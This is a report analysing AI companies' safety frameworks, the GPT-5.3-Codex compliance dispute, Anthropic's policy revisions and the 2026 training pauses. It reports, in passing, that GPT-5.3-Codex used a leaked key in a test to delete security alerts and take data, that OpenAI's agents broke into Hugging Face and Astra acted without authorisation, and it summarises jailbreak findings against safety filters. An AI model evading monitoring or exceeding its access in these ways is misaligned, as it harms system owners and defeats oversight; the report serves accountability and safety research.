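OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of deploying it without the misalignment safeguards its framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that a model needs those safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. OpenAI had already called its own wording "ambiguous" in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) and conceded that readers might think the safeguards applied to every model that was High in cybersecurity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

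The text favours the critics. OpenAI's table described the danger in one column and the required safeguards in the next, and it mentioned autonomy only in the danger column. Someone checking what OpenAI had to do would look in the safeguards column, where the duty does not depend on autonomy. OpenAI's reading does fit the clause's purpose, because a model that can hack but cannot work alone for long is less likely to escape its controls.

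OpenAI probably did not satisfy the stricter reading. Its framework allows it to argue that a model is safe because it cannot act autonomously, and suggests tests of long-range autonomy as evidence. But OpenAI said it had no robust tests of that ability and relied on substitutes such as the benchmark TerminalBench. It also said that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's activity only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a formal report on these safeguards.

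The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

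OpenAI also treated doubt differently for the two abilities. It assumed the model was High in hacking because it could not rule this out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence that the model had it. The framework does not say how much evidence OpenAI needs, so the company could choose a standard of proof for each ability. But a company looking only for the easiest result would have given itself the benefit of the doubt on hacking too.

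The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. Instead, OpenAI published its interpretation in that model's system card and promised to state its meaning more explicitly in future versions of the framework. Six months later, OpenAI was still preparing the next version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

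The dispute could affect more than OpenAI's reputation, because California now requires large AI companies to follow their own frameworks. The state Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

The checkable version of the clause would have prevented the argument about autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex reached the pass marks on all three hacking tests, so the only questions would have been how many employees had access and how much sabotage the monitors had caught. The actual clause still gave OpenAI a reason to explain its interpretation and admit the limits of its monitoring, and those admissions are the best evidence against the company.

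### When safeguards are good enough

Another part of OpenAI's framework is so loosely worded that it is hard to tell what would violate it. OpenAI must not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had testers attack the filter meant to block dangerous hacking requests. They spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a safeguard across many different requests. They found six that worked on every sample request and 14 that worked on most.

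The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak worked on about 78% of the requests in a set OpenAI supplied. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult examples, the filter caught 77.8% of the user messages and 88.8% of the model answers that it should have caught.

OpenAI decided that these jailbreaks were "not blocking" and said it would fix the flaws. It argued that getting past the filter would take a lot of effort, and that account monitoring and bans would catch some of the attackers who succeeded. OpenAI may well have been right, since the filter was only one of several safeguards and ordinary requests would be easier to classify.

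But OpenAI's published summary gives no pass mark for the jailbreak tests, so nobody outside the company can tell what result would have stopped the release. If the testers had found 60 universal jailbreaks, OpenAI could have given the same answer. The internal report may have included a pass mark, since the company's framework requires staff to decide how well each safeguard must work.

xAI's promise to share its evaluation results was clearer, so outsiders could easily see the problem when it released Grok 4 without a model card. Even there, xAI could say that its framework was still a draft and did not yet bind it.

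More exact wording would have made it much harder for OpenAI to defend itself over GPT-5.3-Codex. It would have made less difference in the dispute over Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4, because Anthropic replied that it had replaced the old policy.

### How the twelve frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much companies commit to in their frameworks. They adapted risk management methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. They grouped the criteria under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company's decisions. Within each heading, they gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

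The researchers graded each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary provision). A company got less credit for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". One researcher graded the first three headings and another graded governance, then two more checked the results for consistency. They published their reasons for all 780 grades.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Companies could make much firmer commitments by adopting provisions from one another's frameworks. A company that adopted the highest-scoring provision for each criterion across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median.

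A framework combining the companies' best provisions would score 75% on governance, where the median is 20%, but only 39% on risk analysis, where the median is 17%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies did best on explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%.

These scores measure only what companies wrote, so a company that ignores its own detailed promises can still score well. Stelling and colleagues also focused more on whether a framework contained a provision than on how good the provision was. A company could get credit for a capability threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

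The overall score is also only a rough guide to how exact a framework is. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, which are easy to check, yet they got only 16% and 11% overall. This is because the grade also covers audits, risk committees and much else that has little to do with exact triggers. Graders who look at other evidence rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' other safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

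### Whether companies kept their White House pledges

Grading what companies did is harder. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) examines eight pledges that fifteen companies made to the US government in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. Like safety frameworks, these pledges are voluntary, and several of the companies that made them also have frameworks. But the pledges cover subjects such as privacy and watermarking as well as extreme risks.

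The researchers turned the pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers graded every company independently, and all four then discussed the disagreements.

The graders initially agreed on only 76% of the 480 answers, and the researchers blame much of the disagreement on the pledges' vague wording. Even careful readers did not reach the agreement that the British government asked of safety tests in 2023.

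| Company | Framework text, mid-2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | White House pledges, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| G42 | 24% | Did not sign |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | Did not sign |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% |
| Magic | 11% | Did not sign |
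| Naver | 10% | Did not sign |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The 16 signatories averaged 53%. Of those without a framework in the table, IBM scored 53%, Salesforce 50%, and Adobe, Palantir, Inflection, Stability AI and Scale AI 37% each. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies that scored well in one study mostly scored well in the other. This may be because companies that make firmer promises also keep them better. But publishing information raises a company's score in both studies, so a company that publishes a lot will do well in both, however it behaves.

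Companies scored highest on the pledge to watermark AI-generated sound and images or otherwise record their origin, averaging 92%. Half of them mostly passed by default because they made no such content with their own models, and the other half averaged 84%. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with eight scoring zero, and 17% on securing model weights, with eleven scoring zero. Every company published information about what its models could do, which also helps to sell them.

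A company that scored zero may still have kept its pledge. Only one of the eight pledges required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Some of the eleven companies that scored zero on securing weights do little model development, so the pledge hardly applied to them.

This weakens the argument that companies keep easy promises, such as watermarking, and neglect expensive ones, such as security. Companies with nothing to watermark raised the watermarking average, and companies that kept their security private may have lowered the security average. Wang and colleagues also did not measure what companies would have done without the pledges, so even a perfect score would not show that a pledge had changed anything. They recommend that companies report publicly on what they did to meet each pledge, for example six months after making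 it.

### Whether good tests can be written in advance

OpenAI's changes to its hacking tests support the companies' defence that nobody can write good tests years ahead. In April 2025, the month it adopted its current framework, OpenAI introduced a test in which a model attacks a simulated computer network. In July it replaced some of its hacking puzzles because they were trivial or no longer tested anything useful. By February 2026 it had added simulated networks three times. If it had written pass marks for the April tests into the framework, it would soon have been bound to tests it considered outdated.

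An exact test can also produce a wrong result. In one simulation, GPT-5.3-Codex had to steal a piece of information without setting off too many security alerts. It set off too many, but found a key that the testers had accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the alerts and took the information. After OpenAI removed the key, the model failed. A rule that only counted successes would have given opposite results before and after the fix, though the model was equally capable both times.

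Deciding whether a model is dangerous takes judgement, but a company can still make a checkable promise without choosing its tests years ahead. OpenAI already sets pass marks for its automated tests before using them. If it published the tests and marks a few weeks before testing each model, outsiders could see whether it changed the marks after seeing the results. Where publishing the details would help attackers, it could give them to an outside auditor instead.

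The need for judgement also doesn't excuse the wording that caused the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could have said, without predicting anything about future models, whether it would require the safeguards for every model that was High in cybersecurity or only for autonomous ones. A company can also set a date for publishing a system card without a better science of testing.

A company that expects outsiders to hold it to every word may promise less if the wording has to be exact. It could partly avoid this problem by keeping its discretion and having an outside auditor review its decisions. The company would judge from all the evidence whether a model was dangerous, and the auditor would publish whether it agreed. Anthropic's mid-2025 policy partly did this by promising an outside review about once a year. However, as Stelling and colleagues note, Anthropic limited the review to whether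 it had followed its own procedures, so the reviewers' job did not include deciding whether it had judged its models correctly.

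## Why and when companies revise their frameworks

More exact wording does not help once a company replaces the text, as Anthropic did with its promise to define ASL-4. Some revisions correct a rule that turned out to be mistaken, while others relieve the company of a burden it had accepted. Companies tend to describe both kinds as learning, so knowing when a company has a motive to weaken its commitments helps to tell them apart.

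### How a good promise becomes worth breaking

A company can have good reason to make a promise and later have good reason to break it, even if nothing surprising has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency. A company that makes a conditional promise gains trust immediately, but it has to give something up only if the condition is met. By then it already has the trust, so it compares what it would lose by keeping the promise with what it would lose by breaking it.

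The numbers in this example are invented. In 2023, a company promises to pause for six months if it trains a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready. The promise earns it $500 million worth of trust from staff, customers and governments. A pause would cost $2 billion in lost sales, but the company puts the chance of ever needing one at 20%, so the expected cost is $400 million. The promise is therefore worth making even if the company intends to keep it.

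Three years later, the company has the dangerous model and no safeguards. Pausing would certainly cost $2 billion. Amending the promise would cost $600 million in damaged reputation. Without safeguards, the model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $500 billion, so the expected harm is $5 billion. The company would bear a tenth of that, or $500 million, through lawsuits and lost business. Amending would therefore cost the company an expected $1.1 billion, which is $900 million less than pausing.

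Spending $2 billion to avoid $5 billion of expected harm is worth it for the world as a whole. The company declines because other people would bear 90% of the harm. It would keep its promise only if it bore more than 28% of the harm, the share at which amending the promise would also cost it $2 billion.

The choice changes if rivals have to pause as well, because customers who cannot switch to another company's model will mostly wait.

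| Cost to the company (invented numbers) | Rivals keep selling | Rivals pause too |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for six months | $2 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Amend the promise and release the model | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Cheaper choice | Amend | Pause |

This works only if something other than goodwill makes the rivals keep their promises. A company that released its model while the others were pausing could take their customers. If that brought in an extra $500 million, amending would cost only $600 million, again less than pausing. Every company has the same incentive, so voluntary promises can fail even if all the companies would prefer a joint pause.

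A pause also prevents less harm if rivals release equally dangerous models in the meantime. It might then prevent only $1 billion of expected harm, which is less than it would cost, and amending the promise could be the right decision for everyone. Anthropic has made this kind of argument for its largest revision.

A company may also learn, after making its promise, that the danger is smaller than it thought. If tests showed that the chance of disaster was one in ten thousand, the expected harm would be $50 million, and hardly anyone would want a pause that cost $2 billion.

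### Signs of learning and signs of retreat

Outsiders cannot see a company's motives, but they can look at four features of a revision, one of which is whether it tightens or loosens a rule. A company that tightens a rule is rarely retreating from it, although the stricter rule may be easy to follow. Loosening a rule may or may not be a retreat.

A company that publishes a draft a month before the new version takes effect gives staff and critics time to object. Anthropic requires itself only to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, and its version history shows no revision so far that was published before that day.

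A change is also more suspicious when a company makes it days before a launch that the old rule might have delayed than when no launch depends on it. However, a company may notice a fault in a rule only when it first tries to apply the rule.

The most useful sign of why a company revised a rule is the evidence it cites. If the company could have made the same argument when it adopted the rule, the argument does not explain the revision, and the company may have acted because complying was about to become burdensome.

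The table applies these signs, apart from notice, to the main revisions from October 2024 to February 2026.

| Revision | Direction | What was close | Evidence cited | Looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Mostly looser | No model near ASL-3 | A year of running the tests | Mostly learning on tests |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Mostly stricter | Claude Opus 4, 52 days later | Abilities do not fall into neat levels | Mostly learning |
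| OpenAI, April 2025 | Both | The o3 and o4-mini models, a day later | Mainly arguments about scope and rivals | Retreat on persuasion, mixed elsewhere |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Looser | Claude Opus 4, eight days later | None that was new | Small retreat |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Looser on stopping, stricter on reporting | A threshold that was getting harder to rule out | Unclear test results and little government action | Both |

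### Anthropic's revisions before it used ASL-3

When it released version 2 of its policy, Anthropic admitted four lapses under the first version. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it try several times. Tests in one area were not designed to provide the sixfold safety margin. The company also replaced some of its autonomy tests without clearly settling whether it had to amend the policy first.

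Anthropic then doubled the maximum interval between tests to six months. It said the three-month limit had pushed teams to run tests often when they should have been improving them, a problem it could hardly have known about before trying the limit. This was a better reason for the change than the three-day delay, which hardly required it.

It also dropped the fixed safety margin, because it had found that nobody could yet reliably predict how far a model was from a threshold. This is a fair lesson from experience, but version 2 replaced the margin with only informal estimates, so outsiders could no longer check that the tests would give enough warning before a model reached a threshold.

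Version 2.1 made the policy stricter in one important respect by adding a threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme. In the changelog, Anthropic also acknowledged giving up its commitment to prepare tests for the next safety level in advance, more than five months after version 2 had removed it. The company said it did so because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups.

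The revision of 14 May 2025 changed a footnote about insiders. Until then, ASL-3 security had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It therefore excluded a skilled engineer who wanted to sell the weights to criminals and an ordinary employee blackmailed by a foreign government, both of whom were arguably covered before.

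Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. It thought the danger from weapons came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so protecting against them would not reduce the risk much. A model that could automate research was dangerous because it might sabotage the company from inside, which does not usually require anyone to steal it.

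The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks, because one employee could give everyone a model without safeguards by posting the weights online. Anthropic may still be right that a jailbreak was the more likely route. But it had written both thresholds by October 2024, and its explanation doesn't rely on anything it learned afterwards. It could have excluded these insiders seven months earlier, when no launch depended on the decision.

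Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been. Its staff had disagreed about whether the old wording covered skilled employees, so the new footnote might have confirmed what some of them already believed. But Anthropic chose the less demanding reading eight days before it first had to meet the standard, and it did not say how many employees it had excluded. This is the clearest retreat among Anthropic's revisions, although the company probably gave up little.

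### Clauses about competitors

Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic widened its competitor clause. The clause began in 2023 as an exception for extreme emergencies, and version 2 extended it to cover any rival with a dangerous model and weaker safeguards. Anthropic put the wider clause in a footnote, while the main text still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection.

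OpenAI added its own competitor clause in April 2025. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own safeguards for the same kind of danger, on three conditions:

- OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
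- It must keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

The last condition sets a minimum that depends on the rival's safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of requests for help with a pathogen and the rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could let its figure fall to 50% and still be the more careful of the two. It would also have to argue that the change added little risk, which would be easier once anyone looking for help could get it from the rival. A third company that compared itself with OpenAI could then lower its safeguards too.

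A competitor clause can still be more honest than an absolute promise. In the invented example, the company breaks its promise to pause because its rivals keep selling. If it had said at the start that it would pause only when they did, nobody would have relied on it to pause alone. It would also have won less trust in 2023, which gives companies a reason to put such a clause in a footnote.

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy required strong safeguards unless Anthropic could point to a careless competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes weaker requirements the default and adds stronger ones in two situations. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can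 make such an argument, it must delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

A model counts as highly capable only if it could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The old policy required stronger safeguards when Anthropic was unsure about a model's abilities, but these clauses don't require it to delay when it is unsure about competitors, and companies usually know little about what their rivals are training.

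### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

Persuasion was one of four categories of danger in OpenAI's 2023 framework. A model that scored high on persuasion after safeguards could not be released. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium in this category, one level below that limit, and in April 2025 it removed the category.

OpenAI's main argument was that persuasion fell outside its framework's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A persuasive chatbot is more likely to cause harm gradually, by slightly misleading many voters or customers. OpenAI instead addresses persuasion by investigating misuse and setting usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning.

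Handling persuasion through usage rules is reasonable, but OpenAI could have done so in 2023. When it dropped its persuasion category, it had not reported finding that persuasive models were less dangerous than it once thought. Google DeepMind had much the same evidence and added a level for harmful manipulation five months later. The usage rules also don't specify a level of ability at which OpenAI would have to withhold a model, as the old category did.

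OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the day after it published the new framework. There is no public sign that either model would have scored high in the persuasion category, so the timing does not show that OpenAI removed it to release them. The change still looks like a retreat because OpenAI gave up a limit without citing new evidence.

The same revision tightened other rules, including those on misalignment and on developing Critical models. OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the Critical level.

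### What version 3.0 took away and added

Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could automate leading research teams, it recommends that every developer have security strong enough to stop most attempts at theft by states. Anthropic itself promises to complete ambitious security research projects, keep central records of its AI development, and use AI to search those records for threats. It does not promise to reach the recommended level of security alone.

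Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which describes one model, the report covers all of Anthropic's public models and the internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The report must estimate the overall danger and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

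Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers see nearly everything, must have no financial interest in the company, and publish their comments. Anthropic said none of its models required such a review yet, but that it was already running trials.

Besides removing the duty to pause, Version 3.0 dropped the threshold for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher and kept only a higher one, as Williams and Freund point out. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that crossing the lower threshold was becoming harder to rule out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company, once a model reached that threshold, to make a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic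 still has to describe the risk of sabotage in its Risk Reports, but it does not have to show that the risk is acceptable.

The new policy also no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons or hacking. Anthropic had never set a threshold for hacking, but in version 2.2 it had promised to test for it and record any important results. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such dangers were unlikely to be catastrophic. Six months later, OpenAI concluded that the hacking ability of one of its models might be catastrophic.

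### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic gave three reasons that together made the old policy unworkable. Its tests often could not establish whether a model was dangerous, so it could not persuade others to act. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. And the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

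Anthropic also argued that pausing while other developers continued could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the competitor clause, but then it would have had a motive to claim that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could openly drop the promise and offer something else. They prefer the third option, and they value the reports and the roadmap because no other leading company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

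They also complain that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports. They worry that other companies may copy the weaker promises without the reports. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for it. And they say Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases the most capable models.

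Mowshowitz is harsher, reading version 3.0 as leaving "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about which models Anthropic may release. He complains that Anthropic both promises to make good arguments and decides which arguments are good.

Anthropic withdrew its promise before it fell due, which other critics describe as breaking it. The board could change the policy, the competitor clause had made the duty conditional since 2024, and Anthropic has not said that it ever released a model that the old policy would have held back. But withdrawing a promise still lets down people who have already made decisions based on it, as Anthropic employees and outside supporters had. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct that impression.

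### Whether Anthropic could have known in 2023

METR's proposed competitor clause and the emergency exception in Anthropic's first policy both date from 2023, so anyone writing a promise to pause at that time knew the danger of pausing if other companies didn't.

Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that some of the higher safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" for it to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed them. Yet in May 2025 it still wrote in its policy that the required safeguards, which included protection against theft by states, were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". If Anthropic already doubted this, it should have said so in the policy.

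Anthropic supports its case with a 2024 report, published before version 2, in which RAND calls the highest level of security, SL5, "currently not possible". But Anthropic recommends the level below, SL4, to the industry, and the report does not show that SL4 is impossible. SL5 could still have become relevant, because under the old policy the most demanding threshold might have required more than protection against state theft.

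The politics were much harder to foresee. In late 2023, the British government hosted a summit on AI safety, and regulation seemed to be gaining support. Anthropic could not have known that this support would fade, but it could have anticipated the possibility and written down what it would do in that case.

Anthropic probably learned most about its tests. People knew in 2023 that the science of testing models was young, but the company says its thresholds turned out far more ambiguous than it had expected. Only a real model, and a long laboratory trial that still gave no clear answer, showed how wide the gap was between failing to prove that a model is safe and proving that it is dangerous. The pressure on staff to conclude that models were below the thresholds was also easier to recognise once they had felt it.

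However, this lesson supports only part of the revision. The old policy already required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous when in doubt. Unclear tests therefore explain why Anthropic lost hope of persuading governments, but don't by themselves explain why it should stop requiring adequate safeguards for its own models. Anthropic justifies that change with the argument about rivals, which was available from the beginning.

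Version 3.0 therefore reflects some learning and a good deal of time inconsistency. Anthropic's promise depended on governments and rivals taking similar steps. They had not done so, and Anthropic withdrew the promise perhaps a year or two before keeping it would have become difficult. It did this openly and before any model made the decision necessary, which is better than changing the policy in a footnote days before a launch. But a policy that stated the condition in 2023 would have better served the people who relied on the promise.

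### The versions after 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. By then it was releasing new models every few weeks, so almost any revision would have come close to a launch, and the timing gives little evidence of why Anthropic revised the policy.

In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified the threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 had described a model that could compress two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 explains that it means twice the progress. If computing power and efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two such years in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that, so the clarification makes the threshold harder to reach. But version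 3.1 also added that the threshold is reached if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

The same version states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it. Anthropic could already do this, and the statement creates no commitment that outsiders can hold the company to.

Version 3.2, later that month, is the clearest case of tightening. It let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of any Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Before this, no review was compulsory until Anthropic had a highly capable model, but the Trust can now request one earlier.

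In May, version 3.3 of Anthropic's framework changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the new wording matches the danger better, but does not say in its summary whether the threshold is now easier or harder to reach, which is one of the most important facts about any revision. Readers have to compare the two texts to find out.

Version 3.4, of 8 July, narrowed the research threshold. Suppose that AI improves by ten points this year, as it did last year, but would have improved by only four without help from AI. This could have counted as double the normal rate under version 3.1, but it does not under version 3.4, because the overall pace has not increased. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace suggests the trend will continue. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult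 to operationalize".

The explanation is plausible, and nobody had tried to define such a threshold in detail before. But the change matters more than its length suggests. The same threshold determines when outside review is required and when Anthropic must delay a model because it is ahead of its rivals, so a narrower definition postpones both requirements.

Version 3.4 also reduced the number of people who must have access to the complete Risk Reports, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said the company was growing and that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. But it must now disclose in general terms when it removes something from the public version.

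Across these revisions, Anthropic mostly tightened its rules on reporting and review and loosened its rules on when it must stop or what it must have in place before proceeding. That fits the incentive in the invented example, since publishing a report burdens a company far less than pausing. Reports can still be valuable, but the pattern suggests that how burdensome a rule was influenced whether Anthropic kept it.

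### How the roadmap has gone

The Frontier Safety Roadmap gives an early indication of whether Anthropic will meet its nonbinding public goals. Anthropic (2026) lists changes with their dates, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording, so outsiders can compare the changes with the original.

| Goal | Original target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic reported two projects on 2 April |
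| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Plan a research environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a particular model | 30 September 2026 | Built and tried on real traffic |
| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty programme does | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
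| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |

The jailbreak goal produced the best result. In February, Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would meet this goal. It built an automated system and compared it with the bounty participants who had attacked its biological weapons filters between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

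Anthropic designed this test and judged the result itself, and had not yet published the full details. The original goal also mentioned chemical weapons, while the comparison covered only biological ones. But the company had said in advance what it would compare, and it finished almost three months early without the threat of a pause. This supports Karnofsky's view that a difficult but reachable goal can motivate people without a penalty.

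The postponed security plan is a less clear case. Anthropic moved the deadline by four and a half months so that staff could work on a long list of ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more good. It announced the change ten days before the original deadline and gave its reasons. When it declared the goal broadly achieved, it acknowledged that it had not focused on the physical security controls the project was supposed to include. The decision may have been sensible, but outsiders cannot judge it because they cannot see the list of improvements that took priority.

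The retired goal concerned Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Part of the goal was to regularly check training data for conflicts with the constitution. Anthropic tried this, but it caught nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped doing it routinely. A later trial again found nothing. This is a good example of learning from experience, because Anthropic cites a result it could not have had in February.

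Another part of the goal was to test Anthropic's arguments that its models were safe, using models deliberately trained to misbehave. The company did some of this testing, but "not as extensively as we had intended", and gave no evidence that the remaining tests were unnecessary. It retired the whole goal 18 days after the deadline, although it had said it would try not to weaken goals simply because it could not carry them out.

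Anthropic said it would think further about which alignment goals would be most useful and promised to keep the public constitution up to date in the meantime. But its roadmap of 19 October had no new alignment goal with a target date. In the same document, Anthropic says its systems could plausibly automate the work of leading research teams as soon as early 2027.

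## Whether the pauses of 2026 came from the frameworks

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, but over the next nine months it kept one model from general release, halted some tests, suspended part of its training and postponed its next large training run. OpenAI also paused work several times that year. Several of these steps followed incidents that might have stopped work even at a company without a safety framework, so they don't clearly show that the frameworks constrain companies.

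### Four questions about a pause

Four questions help to separate a pause that a framework caused from one that merely happened at a company with a framework:

- Did the framework in force require the step?
- Did the company cite the framework when it explained the step?
- Did the company have another reason that was enough by itself, such as an incident, an inquiry or a security flaw?
- Would the company have taken the step without the framework?

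Outsiders have to infer whether a framework caused a halt. It very probably did if a clause orders the halt, the company cites that clause at the time and nothing else has gone wrong. A citation alone is weak evidence, because a company can cite its framework to make an embarrassing halt look planned. The lack of a citation doesn't rule the framework out, since staff may follow a rule without mentioning it in public.

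| Step in 2026 | Required by the framework? | Framework cited? | Another sufficient reason? | Likely without the framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to partners, April | No | Only to say it did not require the step | The model's hacking ability | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, summer | Not clearly | Only in connection with Astra | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face | Very probably |
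| Anthropic halts hacking tests and pauses some training, summer | No known clause | No | Incidents involving its own models | Very probably |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models, September | Arguably, for Critical models | Not in the reasons quoted in the press | A gap in its network restrictions | Probably |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Arguably | Not by name | The model's unauthorised behaviour | Unclear |
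| Anthropic postpones pretraining, November | No known clause | No | No incident, but a risk of theft and public pressure | Probably |

OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August is stronger evidence that the frameworks constrain companies than any of these six cases. Axios reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". OpenAI also said that Astra had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

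### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to a few partners, for defensive security work. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision not to release the model generally "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

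Anthropic's policy could hardly have required it to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, because version 3.0, released on 24 February, had no rule on hacking. The previous version covered hacking but would not have required the restriction either. The policy stopped covering hacking on the same day that staff got access to the first early version of Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability would soon persuade the company to withhold it. This timing does not show that Anthropic dropped hacking because of the model, since it had been discussing a policy like version 3.0 for more than a year.

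As another new precaution, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before giving staff access, to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. The company attributed the review to its concern about the model's general abilities and did not cite a rule.

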